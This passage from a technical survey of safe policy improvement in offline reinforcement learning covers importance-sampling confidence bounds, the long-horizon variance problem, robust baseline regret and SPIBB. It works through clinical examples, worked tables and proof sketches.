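| Drugs given | Probability under the doctors | Probability under the candidate | Weight | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 40% |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 50% |
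| B, A | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 50% |
| B, B | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 70% |

The doctors cure 52.5% of patients. The weighted results average (0.16 · 40% + 0.64 · 50% + 0.64 · 50% + 2.56 · 70%) / 4 = 62.4%, which is the candidate policy's true cure rate. The estimator is unbiased if the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the candidate uses a drug that the doctors never prescribe, the estimate is too low on average, so a lower bound built on it remains valid.

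This argument doesn't use the Markov property, and the states may be continuous or only partly observed. The guarantee is frequentist. But the analyst must know the baseline's action probabilities, and the future must resemble the past.

### From an average to a lower bound

If the weighted returns lie between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound that is b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) below their average over n test trajectories. In the two-visit example, b is 2.56, so with 800 of the 1,000 records in the test set and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.111. Even if the average is exactly 0.624, the lower bound is 0.513, just under the doctors' 0.525. The algorithm therefore rejects a policy that would cure nearly ten more patients in every hundred.

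With more steps, b quickly becomes enormous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the companion paper that supplies the algorithm's bound, gives an example from a 20-step version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative. An empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance and divides b by n instead of √n, still gave a bound of about −130,000.

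The remedy is to cap each weighted return Xᵢ at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. Writing Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), with average Ȳ and sample variance V, the bound is

ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The threshold c replaces the impossible value of one billion in the bound. A low c discards real returns, while a high c increases the bound's last term. For Mountain Car, the best value was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed value, gave 0.055. The threshold must not depend on the data it caps, so the algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the test trajectories to choose it.

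Thomas and colleagues also offer two tighter bounds that rely on approximations. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed. In the two-visit example its margin is 0.054, so the lower bound is 0.570 and the candidate passes. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses either bound "semi-safe", because its error rate can exceed δ. In a simulation with a skewed distribution and an allowed error rate of 5%, the exact bound produced no errors in 100,000 trials, which shows how conservative it is. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

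### Choosing what to test

The bound holds for a single policy chosen without using the test data. If an analyst tested two policies on the same data and accepted any that passed, the error probability could reach 2δ. A search through thousands of policies would again favour those whose estimates were high by chance.

In the clinic with fifty rare treatments, a candidate policy chosen from the training set might well use a rare treatment that happened to succeed there. But the doctors gave each rare treatment to only 0.15% of patients, so each test record of that treatment has an importance weight of about 667, and there are at most three such records. The lower bound on the candidate's performance is therefore far below the baseline's 58%, and the clinic keeps its current policy.

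Testing a candidate that has a high estimated return but can't pass wastes the test. The search therefore uses the training set to predict the lower bound each policy would get on a test set of the known size. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those predicted to pass or, if there are none, the policy with the highest predicted bound. This search still overfits when there is little data, so Thomas and colleagues mix the candidate with the baseline, choosing the proportions by cross-validation. In an equal mixture, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

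Such a mixture moves towards the baseline equally in every state. The test also accepts or rejects the policy as a whole. If a candidate treats infected patients better but there are few records for hospital patients, noise in the hospital data can cause the whole policy to be rejected. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* criticizes this all-or-nothing choice. It also criticizes bounding the returns of the candidate and the baseline separately, which makes the comparison so strict that the baseline can fail when compared with itself.

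### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 4 × 4 grid, Mountain Car and a simulated advertising problem built from a large company's data, with δ = 0.05 throughout. On Mountain Car, the version with the exact bound never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

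They also ran an incremental version, which deploys each policy that passes, collects new data with it and repeats the search. With the bootstrap, this version could certify improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. It made no errors on the grid or in advertising, and its error rate on Mountain Car stayed below 0.6%. These results are reassuring about the approximate bounds, but results on three problems can't establish that the bounds are safe elsewhere. The incremental version also reuses old test data, so strictly speaking the guarantee no longer holds after the first change of policy.

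The risk of accepting a bad policy accumulates over repeated tests, even with fresh test data each time. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds by 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ, which is 50% for ten rounds at δ = 0.05.

The companion paper shows how much data the exact bound can require. In another advertising simulator, each visitor saw up to 20 advertisements. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the proposed one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. Thomas and colleagues needed two million trajectories before the 95% lower bound, at 0.077, exceeded the existing policy's return. With five million, the bound reached 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting two million trajectories was feasible there, but few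 hospitals could collect as many. In a later benchmark by Laroche and colleagues, the method was nearly safe but improved less than SPIBB.

### The horizon problem

If the candidate in the two-visit example always prescribes B, each visit where the patient received B contributes a ratio of 2. The weight is 4 for patients who received B twice and 0 for everyone else. With 20 visits, the nonzero weight is 2²⁰, about a million, and only about one patient in a million has it.

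Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved this in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. In a clinical version of their example, an infection clears only if the patient receives treatment B at every one of H visits. The doctors in the data decided whether to prescribe B by tossing a fair coin at each visit. The candidate policy always prescribes B, so its true return is 1. The importance sampling estimate from n records has variance (2^H − 1)/n, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 300 records for two visits and about 105 million for twenty. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights and usually varies less, has the same problem. Its estimate is 0 until the data include a patient who received B at every visit, and 1 from then on. With 20 visits, it takes about 727,000 records to have an even chance of including such a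 patient. The usual result is a missed improvement, because the test rejects the candidate when the data contain no successes.

The weights grow faster the more the two policies differ. If the doctors choose treatments by tossing a coin, a candidate that prescribes B 55% of the time has a mean squared weight of only 1.2 after 20 visits. The figure is about 470 for a candidate that prescribes B 80% of the time, and about a million for one that always prescribes it. The longer the horizon, therefore, the smaller the change in policy that the method can certify.

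### Tighter tests since 2015

Some of the later gains come from better inequalities, including a recent kind based on betting. To test whether the true mean could be as low as z, imagine a gambler who starts with wealth 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ν(X/z − 1) after each weighted return X, where ν is a fixed stake between 0 and 1. If the true mean is z or less, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of finishing with 1/δ or more is at most δ. The lower bound is the largest z for which the gambler finishes with at least 1/δ. A return of zero reduces the gambler's wealth only by the fraction ν, and the calculation doesn't use the largest possible return.

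In the two-visit example, with 800 test records in exactly the expected proportions and ν = 0.05, the bound is about 0.547. The candidate now passes without an assumption of normality. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) develops such bounds for one-step decisions. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses one on validation data for policy improvement and notes that it is often tighter for skewed importance-sampling statistics. Another approach smooths the weights logarithmically instead of applying the hard cap. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the resulting bounds are valid for both selecting and evaluating a policy.

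Testing the difference between the policies' returns, instead of the candidate's return alone, can bring a larger gain. Suppose the clinic with fifty rare treatments wants to give everyone the usual one, which would raise its success rate by 2.25 percentage points. With 1,600 test records, the candidate's estimated return has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a t-test against the baseline's known rate passes only about half the time. The estimated difference has a standard error of 0.4 points, because most of the chance variation in which patients recovered affects both policies' estimates and cancels out, so a test on the difference almost always passes.

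*Policy Learning with Abstention* tests the difference in value between a candidate and the baseline. Its candidates keep the baseline wherever several near-optimal policies disagree, which makes the choice between the two less all-or-nothing. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method improved on the baseline more often and by a larger margin than two versions of the 2015 algorithm, and its error rate stayed within 5%. With 500 records or fewer, simply testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better.

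Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, avoid splitting the data by adding noise to the selection step, a technique from differential privacy that limits how much any one record can influence the choice. After correcting for the remaining influence, they can use the whole data set for both selection and testing. On data about personalised text messages, they report up to 300% better detection of acceptable policies than with other methods. However, both methods cover only single decisions, where the horizon problem doesn't arise.

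### Whether the horizon problem remains

For sequences, one exact remedy is to make fewer decisions. Guo and colleagues show that the worst-case growth falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J) if both policies choose among the same fixed routines of at least J steps. With twenty visits in blocks of five, the growth is 2^4 = 16 instead of 2^20, which is about a million. This helps only when the policies actually have that structure.

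They also propose dropping the older ratios from the weight of each reward. For example, in diabetes treatment, this morning's blood sugar depends little on last week's decisions. If W₁ is the part dropped, W₂ the part kept and r the reward, the bias is the covariance of W₁ with W₂r. Their algorithm estimates this bias and weighs it against the reduction in variance. On a problem made of fifty nearly independent episodes, it cut the mean squared error about tenfold. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) instead drops the ratios from states where the choice of action hardly matters. Both methods give better estimates, but a biased estimate can be too high, so a safety test also needs a bound on the bias. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) makes a similar trade-off, using learned transition models to get approximate bounds from less data.

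Under the Markov property, the state contains everything relevant, so the weights need to correct only for how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there, not for the path to that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits Kallus and Uehara with showing that the best achievable error can then grow polynomially with the horizon. But the analyst has to estimate these new weights. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives conditions on how fast such estimates must improve for the usual confidence intervals to hold, and even then the intervals are valid only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) has the same difficulty with prediction intervals for returns, because the weights become hard to estimate accurately over long windows.

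So the horizon problem remains for tests that assume no more than the 2015 algorithm did, and the Markov property does not always remove it. In Guo and colleagues' 20-visit example, only about one patient in 524,000 reaches the last visit with a cure still possible, so a method that models the transitions would also lack data there. The property helps when many treatment histories lead to the same few states, because every patient who passes through a state then provides evidence about it.

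## Robust baseline regret, 2016

The importance-sampling test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, by Marek Petrik, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Yinlam Chow, instead looks for a policy that departs from the baseline only where the data support a change. The method models the transitions, and its uncertainty set, written Ξ here, is the L1-MDP centred on the observed frequencies.

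### Comparing two policies in the same model

The policy that solves the problem is

π_S = argmax_π min_{M ∈ Ξ} [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)].

The method compares each candidate policy π with the baseline in the model where π does worst relative to the baseline, using that same model to compute both returns. The regret in the paper's title is the baseline's return minus π's return in that model.

If the true model M* is in Ξ, the proof that π_S is safe takes three lines:

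ρ(π_S, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ≥ min_M [ρ(π_S, M) − ρ(π_b, M)], because M* is one of the models;

min_M [ρ(π_S, M) − ρ(π_b, M)] = max_π min_M [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)], by the choice of π_S;

max_π min_M [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)] ≥ min_M [ρ(π_b, M) − ρ(π_b, M)] = 0, because the baseline is one of the candidates.

With Weissman's radii, Ξ contains M* with probability at least 1 − δ, so this is the guarantee of safe policy improvement with ζ = 0. The paper assumes a deterministic baseline, but the proof also works for a randomised one.

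The more common test compares the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case:

min_M ρ(π, M) ≥ max_M ρ(π_b, M).

This is also safe, but the two sides may use different models, which can't both be true of the same patient. Petrik and colleagues show the drawback with a small example. The transitions are known in the first state and uncertain in the second. The baseline takes a slightly worse action in the first state and the best action in the second, while the optimal policy takes the best action in both.

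| Policy | Return in the good model | Return in the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy is better than the baseline by 1 whichever model is true, and robust baseline regret selects it. The separate test rejects it because it compares the policy's worst-case return, −9, with the baseline's best-case return, +10. The test would reject any certain gain of up to 20 here, since the baseline's own return varies by 20 between the models. If the uncertain state had a larger effect on the return, the test would reject even larger gains.

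The clinic with fifty rare treatments, which wants to give everyone the usual one, illustrates the effect on the number of records needed. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the estimated cure rates equal the true rates. The shared-model criterion can drop a rare treatment once its highest plausible cure rate is below the usual treatment's lowest, about 55%. This takes 66 records of the rare treatment. The criterion can drop rare treatments one at a time.

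The separate test is much harder to pass. The baseline already gives the usual treatment to 92.5% of patients, so uncertainty about that treatment lowers one side of the test and raises the other, although it almost cancels in the real comparison. Even if the clinic knew the rare treatments' rates exactly, it would need more than 30,000 records of the usual treatment to pass the test.

With only three records of each rare treatment, neither method changes anything, because for each of these treatments Ξ still contains a model in which it cures every patient. With a rectangular set, evidence about one treatment doesn't reduce the uncertainty about another.

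### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A second example from the same paper has two actions and two models. In the first model, action a₁ leads to a further decision, where the baseline's choice gives a reward of 2 and a better choice would give 3. In the second model, a₁ ends the process with a reward of 1. Action a₂ gives a reward of 2 in both models. The baseline takes a₁, so its return is 2 in the first model and 1 in the second.

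| Policy | Gain over the baseline, first model | Gain, second model |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, then the better choice | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| a₂ | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Even mix of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Neither action alone guarantees any gain. A policy that takes a₁ with probability p gains p in the first model and 1 − p in the second, so its guaranteed gain is the smaller of the two, which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. A search restricted to deterministic policies would miss this entire improvement, so no constant factor bounds the loss from the restriction.

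In an ordinary robust MDP with an (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty set, there is never a need to randomise. Here randomising may be necessary, because the uncertain outcome of a₁ affects the baseline's return as well as the candidate's.

### How much the cautious policy can lose

Being no worse than the baseline says little about how close π_S comes to the best policy, π*. Write Φ(π) = ρ(π*, M*) − ρ(π, M*) for the true loss against π*. Let ē(π) be the average L1 radius over the state-action pairs that π visits in the true model, with later visits discounted, and let R_max be the largest absolute reward. The paper proves that

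Φ(π_S) ≤ min{ C · [ē(π*) + ē(π_b)], Φ(π_b) }, where C = 2γR_max / (1 − γ)².

The second term is just the safety result. The first takes three steps.

1. Take any one policy π and ask how much its return can differ between M* and another model in Ξ. Both models lie within e(s, a) of the observed frequencies, so they are at most 2e(s, a) apart. No state's value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ) in size, so the error at one visit changes the return by at most 2e(s, a) · γR_max/(1 − γ). The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which makes the total at most C · ē(π).
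2. The true gain of π_S over the baseline is at least its guaranteed gain. That in turn is at least the guaranteed gain of π*, because π_S has the highest guaranteed gain of all policies. Hence Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_b) − min_M [ρ(π*, M) − ρ(π_b, M)].
3. Replacing the minimum of the difference by min_M ρ(π*, M) − max_M ρ(π_b, M) can only loosen the bound. Rearranged, it becomes [ρ(π*, M*) − min_M ρ(π*, M)] + [max_M ρ(π_b, M) − ρ(π_b, M*)], and step 1 limits each bracket.

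The third step gives up the shared model, which was the point of the criterion, so it is unsurprising that the paper proves exactly the same bound for a method that uses the separate test. The example with −9 and +10 shows which of the two is better, since the bound can't.

The first term is numerically weak. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, C is 760, while no two returns can differ by more than 40. The term is therefore informative only if the two average radii sum to less than about 0.053.

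The bound's form is more informative than its size. It includes only errors at state-action pairs that π* or the baseline visits. The corresponding bound for the optimal policy in M̂ is C times the largest radius over all pairs, so a single untried pair makes it useless. Petrik and colleagues call that guarantee weaker than theirs. This is right when the data cover the pairs unevenly, but if every radius is the same, the first term of their bound is twice as large as the bound for M̂'s optimal policy.

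### Why even evaluating one policy is hard

The worst-case transition probabilities for one policy's return can be found separately for each state-action pair. Finding the worst case for the difference between two policies' returns requires choosing these probabilities jointly, because the same probabilities affect both returns.

Suppose both policies send patients to a hospital ward whose success rate is uncertain. The worst case for the new policy's improvement over the baseline is a low success rate if the new policy sends more patients there than the baseline, and a high one if it sends fewer. But the number of patients each policy sends there depends on uncertain transitions at earlier visits, so the ward's worst-case success rate can't be determined separately from those transitions.

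Petrik and colleagues use this dependence to encode Boolean satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause of a formula true. A clause such as "a or b or not c" is true if any one of its parts is. Nature's choices at one group of states represent the values of the variables, and those at a second group represent the values used in the clauses. The two policies pass through the same states with different transitions and payoffs. Nature can reduce the difference in returns to −2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast method for finding the worst model would also solve satisfiability. A further construction extends the result from evaluating one policy to finding the best one.

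The signs in the written proof are inconsistent in places, but *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) supports the conclusion with a reduction from Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. It shows that deciding whether a fixed policy has a violating model is NP-hard under rectangular uncertainty, even with known rewards and at any fixed rational discount factor between 0 and 1. This reduction also encodes the original problem in a difference between two values under a common model.

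### The approximate algorithm

The problem becomes tractable if the analyst knows the baseline's transitions exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model in Ξ, so maximising the worst-case difference means maximising the worst-case return, which is an ordinary robust MDP problem.

The approximate algorithm assumes this always holds. It sets the radius to zero for the baseline's action in each state, keeps all other radii, and solves the resulting robust MDP. A new action therefore replaces the baseline's only if its worst-case value exceeds the estimated value of the baseline's action.

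Petrik and colleagues defend the assumption in two ways. The baseline often generated the data, so the data should contain many records of its actions. Transition errors also often affect both policies alike, so they cancel in the difference, as in the example with −9 and +10.

The first defence is limited by how the data were collected. If a deterministic baseline generated all the data, no other action appears in the records, and every alternative has the largest possible radius. The algorithm then has little to choose from unless outside knowledge supplies some transitions. If some other policy generated the data, alternatives appear, but the baseline's actions no longer have more records than the others.

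Even a baseline that generated the data visits some states rarely, and a variant of the clinic example shows how badly this can go. Most patients arrive at the main clinic, where the usual treatment cures 60%. A few go straight to one of fifty specialist units, each of which has one established treatment, three recorded patients and a true cure rate of 30%. The main clinic could refer patients to any unit, and these referral transitions are known exactly, so they add no error.

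Each unit's treatment is the baseline's action there, so the algorithm sets that treatment's radius to zero and treats the cure rate in three records as exact. As with the fifty rare treatments, some unit will almost certainly look better than the main clinic, and the algorithm refers everybody to it, if we ignore the effect of the delay. The cure rate falls from about 58% to 30%. The exact criterion avoids this because Ξ contains a model in which that unit cures nobody.

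The second defence fails here as well, since the errors cancel only if both policies visit the uncertain states about equally often. The paper's lemma on model errors, applied once to each policy, makes this precise. The shortfall of the algorithm's policy against the baseline is at most

γR_max / (1 − γ)² · (average baseline error where the new policy goes + average baseline error where the baseline goes).

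Data from the baseline keep the second average small, but the algorithm does nothing to limit the first. Safety therefore depends on the new policy avoiding states the baseline seldom visits.

### Two methods with a safety proof

For comparison, the paper describes two methods that are tractable and provably safe. The first uses the full radii to compute the policy with the highest worst-case return. It returns this policy if its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return, and otherwise returns the baseline. This is safe because the baseline's true return is at most its best case and the new policy's is at least its worst case. But the decision is again all or nothing, and this is the same separate test that rejected a certain gain earlier.

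The second method, the reward-adjusted MDP, does without robust planning. It keeps the observed frequencies and lowers each reward according to the uncertainty about its state-action pair:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γR_max / (1 − γ)) · e(s, a).

The penalty shrinks with the square root of the count because e(s, a) does. An L1 error of e can change the expected value of the next state by at most e · R_max/(1 − γ), and the method subtracts that full amount in advance. A policy's return in the adjusted model is therefore a lower bound on its true return, and an ordinary solver can maximise this bound. The method then applies the same acceptance test.

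The reward penalty makes this method more cautious than the first, because it is calculated as if every action might lead to the best or the worst value any model could contain. In the earlier example of the patient whose next state has a value of 0, 5 or 10, with a radius of 0.4 and γ = 0.95, the worst distribution in the L1 set lowers the discounted expected value by 1.9. With R_max = 1, the reward penalty is 7.6, four times as much. The paper proves that the adjusted return never exceeds the worst-case return over Ξ, so this method can't accept a policy that the first would have to reject.

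Laroche and colleagues later tried both methods on a grid with 25 states and four actions. The robust method fell back on the baseline whenever it had fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Without the acceptance test, it produced worse policies than simply optimising M̂ did. The robust policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and the reward was reliably zero, and never directed it towards the goal.

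The reward-adjusted MDP also failed its acceptance test every time. The theory called for a penalty of about 100/√N in this grid, where the largest reward is 1. Laroche and colleagues got good average results without the test by using 0.003/√N, which is about 33,000 times smaller and too small for the safety proof to apply. With a coefficient of 0.004 the policies avoided the goal, and with 0.002 the penalty made almost no difference. The tuned value still produced some very bad policies on small data sets, and it was clearly unsafe on randomly generated MDPs.

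### The 2016 experiments

Petrik and colleagues compared their approximate algorithm with these two methods and with plain optimisation of M̂. Their first test problem is a grid of 12 columns and three rows that models a customer's interactions with a website. The column is the stage of the interaction and determines the reward, and the row represents something like the customer's satisfaction. Moves left and right fail with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the row, and a failed move sends the customer to a random column. The baseline is the policy that would be best if the row didn't matter.

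Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm outperformed the baseline, and it led the other methods by the most when there were few samples. With few samples, optimising M̂ could produce a policy much worse than the baseline.

These results support mixing old and new actions state by state, but they are weaker evidence of safety. The paper reports average improvement, which can be high even if a few runs fail. Even a full list of outcomes would be weak evidence, because a method that fails in 5% of runs has a 13% chance of no failures in 40 runs. The data also came from a uniformly random policy, so the baseline's actions had no more records than any others, and the first defence of the zero-error assumption did not apply.

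The second problem is trading electricity with a battery that wears out. The policy sets how much to buy or sell based on the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and one of ten price levels. The physics of the battery is known, so only the transitions between the ten prices are unknown, rather than those for 1,000 state-action pairs. The baseline comes from a simplified version of the problem with three price levels. Low prices were more common in the data than high ones, which makes the uncertainty uneven.

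The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, this time over only five runs. The battery owner's trades don't affect tomorrow's price, but under the zero-error assumption the algorithm treats that price as certain after the baseline's action and uncertain after any other. Although this difference in certainty isn't real, it penalizes every departure from the baseline, most heavily where prices have few records. The assumption may have helped for that reason.

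### Three objections and possible replies

Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their benchmarks and gave three reasons.

Their first objection is that the zero-error assumption is too restrictive. If the baseline takes every action with some probability, every radius becomes zero and the algorithm reduces to optimising M̂, as happened in all their experiments. Defending the algorithm as designed for deterministic baselines greatly limits where it applies, because doctors at one clinic rarely all prescribe the same thing, and variation in their choices is what puts alternatives into the data. A deterministic baseline also does not make the algorithm safe, as the example of the specialist units shows.

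They also object that the algorithm is too slow for the many runs needed to test its failure rate. This is the weakest of the three objections, because the algorithm solves one robust MDP, and Laroche and colleagues ran a robust-MDP solver in the same benchmarks. With the later homotopy method, 100,000 runs of the 100-state inventory problem would take a little over half an hour.

Laroche and colleagues' remaining objection is that the algorithm needs a conservative acceptance test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments. They are right that some safeguard is needed, because the published algorithm has neither such a test nor a safety proof. A better test would put a lower bound on the difference between the two policies' returns in a common model. Computing that difference exactly is NP-hard, but an easily computed lower bound would help if it were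 tighter than the one obtained by bounding each policy separately.

All three objections concern the approximation. The exact criterion handles randomised baselines and needs no acceptance test, but nobody can compute it efficiently in general. Laroche and colleagues themselves kept the shared-model comparison as a constraint in their formulation, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the problem as approximate improvement over the baseline in every model of the set.

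### The criterion under unobserved confounding

Later work also compares policies with a baseline in a setting where the worst model is easy to find. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step decisions from records in which an unrecorded factor influenced who received treatment. More records don't remove this bias, so the uncertainty set can't be based on counts.

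They use the marginal sensitivity model, in which the hidden factor may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Λ for patients with the same recorded traits x. At Λ = 1 there is no hidden influence. For larger values, the data determine only an interval, from τ⁻(x) to τ⁺(x), for the average effect of treatment on these patients.

Jin and colleagues mainly study improvement over treating nobody, but they extend the result to any baseline π₀, where π₀(x) is the probability of treatment. They maximise the worst-case improvement over π₀, and the solution is a simple rule:

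- treat everyone with traits x if τ⁻(x) ≥ 0;
- treat no one with traits x if τ⁺(x) ≤ 0;
- keep π₀(x) if the interval contains zero in its interior.

Raising the probability of treatment by d guarantees a gain of only d · τ⁻(x), which is a loss if τ⁻(x) is negative. Lowering it by d guarantees a gain of only −d · τ⁺(x), which is a loss if τ⁺(x) is positive. When the interval [τ⁻(x), τ⁺(x)] contains zero, any move away from the baseline might therefore do harm. No later states link the decisions, so the treatment probability for each type of patient can be chosen separately and the NP-hardness doesn't arise.

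How often the rule changes anything depends on Λ. In a simulation with 2,000 records and a true Λ of about 4.5, a method that assumed no hidden influence treated 95% of people. With a baseline of treating nobody, the improvement criterion achieved its highest average outcome at an assumed Λ of about 2.7. When the assumed Λ exceeded the true value, the criterion was so conservative that one based on worst-case outcomes, with no baseline, did better.

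The same thing happened with data on 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme. At Λ = 1 the criterion assigned training to nearly everyone. At Λ = 1.5 and above it assigned training to almost no one, because the lower end of the interval was below zero for nearly all applicants. A calibration against the programme's random assignment of eligibility had suggested a Λ of 2.5, so the criterion returned the baseline at a plausible setting.

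Jin and colleagues also allowed a third option, letting applicants choose for themselves as they had in the data. The average outcome of that option can be observed, so it needs no worst-case estimate. Under the criterion without a baseline, the learned policy left 98.5% of applicants to their own choice at Λ = 1.5. A known status quo is hard to beat when every alternative is judged by its worst case, even if the criterion doesn't use the status quo as a baseline.

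### Regret against the best policy

In most of decision theory, "minimax regret" refers to a different comparison. The regret of π in a model M is its shortfall against the best policy for that model, and the aim is to minimise the largest such shortfall:

min_π max_M [max_{π′} ρ(π′, M) − ρ(π, M)].

The benchmark now changes with the model, and the baseline no longer appears. Jin and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for their setting. When the interval contains zero, the rule assigns treatment with probability τ⁺/(τ⁺ − τ⁻).

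If treatment might change the cure rate by anything from −10 to +20 percentage points, the minimax-regret rule treats 20/30, or two thirds, of patients. At an effect of +20, it misses a third of the possible gain, or 6.7 points. At −10, it causes two thirds of the possible harm, also 6.7 points. Under the baseline-relative rule, a clinic that currently treats none of these patients would continue to treat none. It could miss the full 20-point gain, but it could not end up worse off than before. Because minimax regret could lower the cure rate by 6.7 points from current practice, it is not a safe policy improvement.

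*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of regret to sequences of decisions. The planner has a finite list of possible models and prepares k deterministic policies in advance. It learns the true model just before deployment and uses the prepared policy that performs best in that model. A rescue team, for example, may train for a few layouts of a disaster area and learn on arrival which roads are blocked. Across the paper's benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and in two of the problems it eliminated regret.

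Even with k = 1 the problem is NP-hard, again by a reduction from satisfiability, but for a different reason. Lutz and colleagues create one model for each clause and let the policy's actions be the truth values, so that a policy has zero regret exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause. The difficulty there is finding the policy, since the planner can easily check a given one by evaluating it in each model on the list. With robust baseline regret over an L1 set, even this check is hard, because the worst case is taken over a continuum of models that can have exponentially many extreme points.

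Preparing several policies also requires someone to identify the true model before the first decision, which a clinic with only a fixed batch of records can't do. The clinic has to commit to one policy while the model is still uncertain, and the choice of benchmark then determines whether it is protected against doing worse than current practice.

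## Copying the baseline where data are scarce: SPIBB, 2019

The exact robust-baseline-regret criterion is safe but cannot be optimized efficiently, and its fast approximation is not safe. Laroche and colleagues therefore changed the objective and restricted where a new policy may depart from the baseline. *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning*, a Microsoft Research blog post about the work, gives the rule as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it". Laroche and colleagues called the method safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), where "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline and is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap.

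### A different objective

Petrik and colleagues maximised the worst-case improvement over the baseline. Laroche and colleagues maximise the return in the estimated MDP and move the worst case into a constraint:

maximise ρ(π, M̂) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ.

Ξ is again the L1-MDP centred on the observed frequencies, but with margins for the rewards as well. Ξ determines only which policies are admissible, and M̂ determines which of them is best.

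ζ therefore limits how much worse than the baseline a new policy can be in any plausible model. In the clinic with fifty rare treatments, if ζ is 0.02, a policy could move 3% of patients from the usual treatment to a rare one that succeeded three times out of three. In the worst plausible model, the rare treatment cures nobody and the usual one cures 65%, so the clinic loses just under two percentage points, which the constraint allows. M̂ predicts a gain of 1.2 points, so this policy scores higher than the baseline under the new objective. The true effect is a loss of 0.9 points. Under the 2016 criterion, the baseline would score higher because the policy's worst-case improvement is negative.

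The new problem is no easier to solve than the old one, because checking the constraint still means comparing two policies in the same uncertain model, which *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* proved NP-hard. SPIBB avoids the check by maximising ρ(π, M̂) over a smaller class of policies, for which a theorem limits the loss in advance. As *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, the algorithm never constructs the L1 set, which is needed only to state the guarantee. The drawback, which Laroche and colleagues accept, is that the resulting policy is generally not the best one the constraint allows.

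### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the data, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N∧.

1. Count the records of each state-action pair and compute M̂.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ records as rare.
3. Start with the baseline as the current policy. Compute the value in M̂ of each action in each state, assuming that the agent follows the current policy afterwards.
4. In each state, give every rare action exactly its baseline probability. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
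5. Return to step 3 with the new policy, and stop when the policy no longer changes.

Apart from step 4, this is ordinary policy iteration. Laroche and colleagues prove that it converges to the policy with the highest return in M̂ among those that copy the baseline on rare pairs. Step 4 takes time proportional to the number of actions, so the algorithm runs about as fast as ordinary policy iteration on M̂. It reduces to ordinary policy iteration when the threshold is zero and returns the baseline when the threshold exceeds every count.

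Take one state with three actions and a threshold of 20.

| Action | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 50 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |

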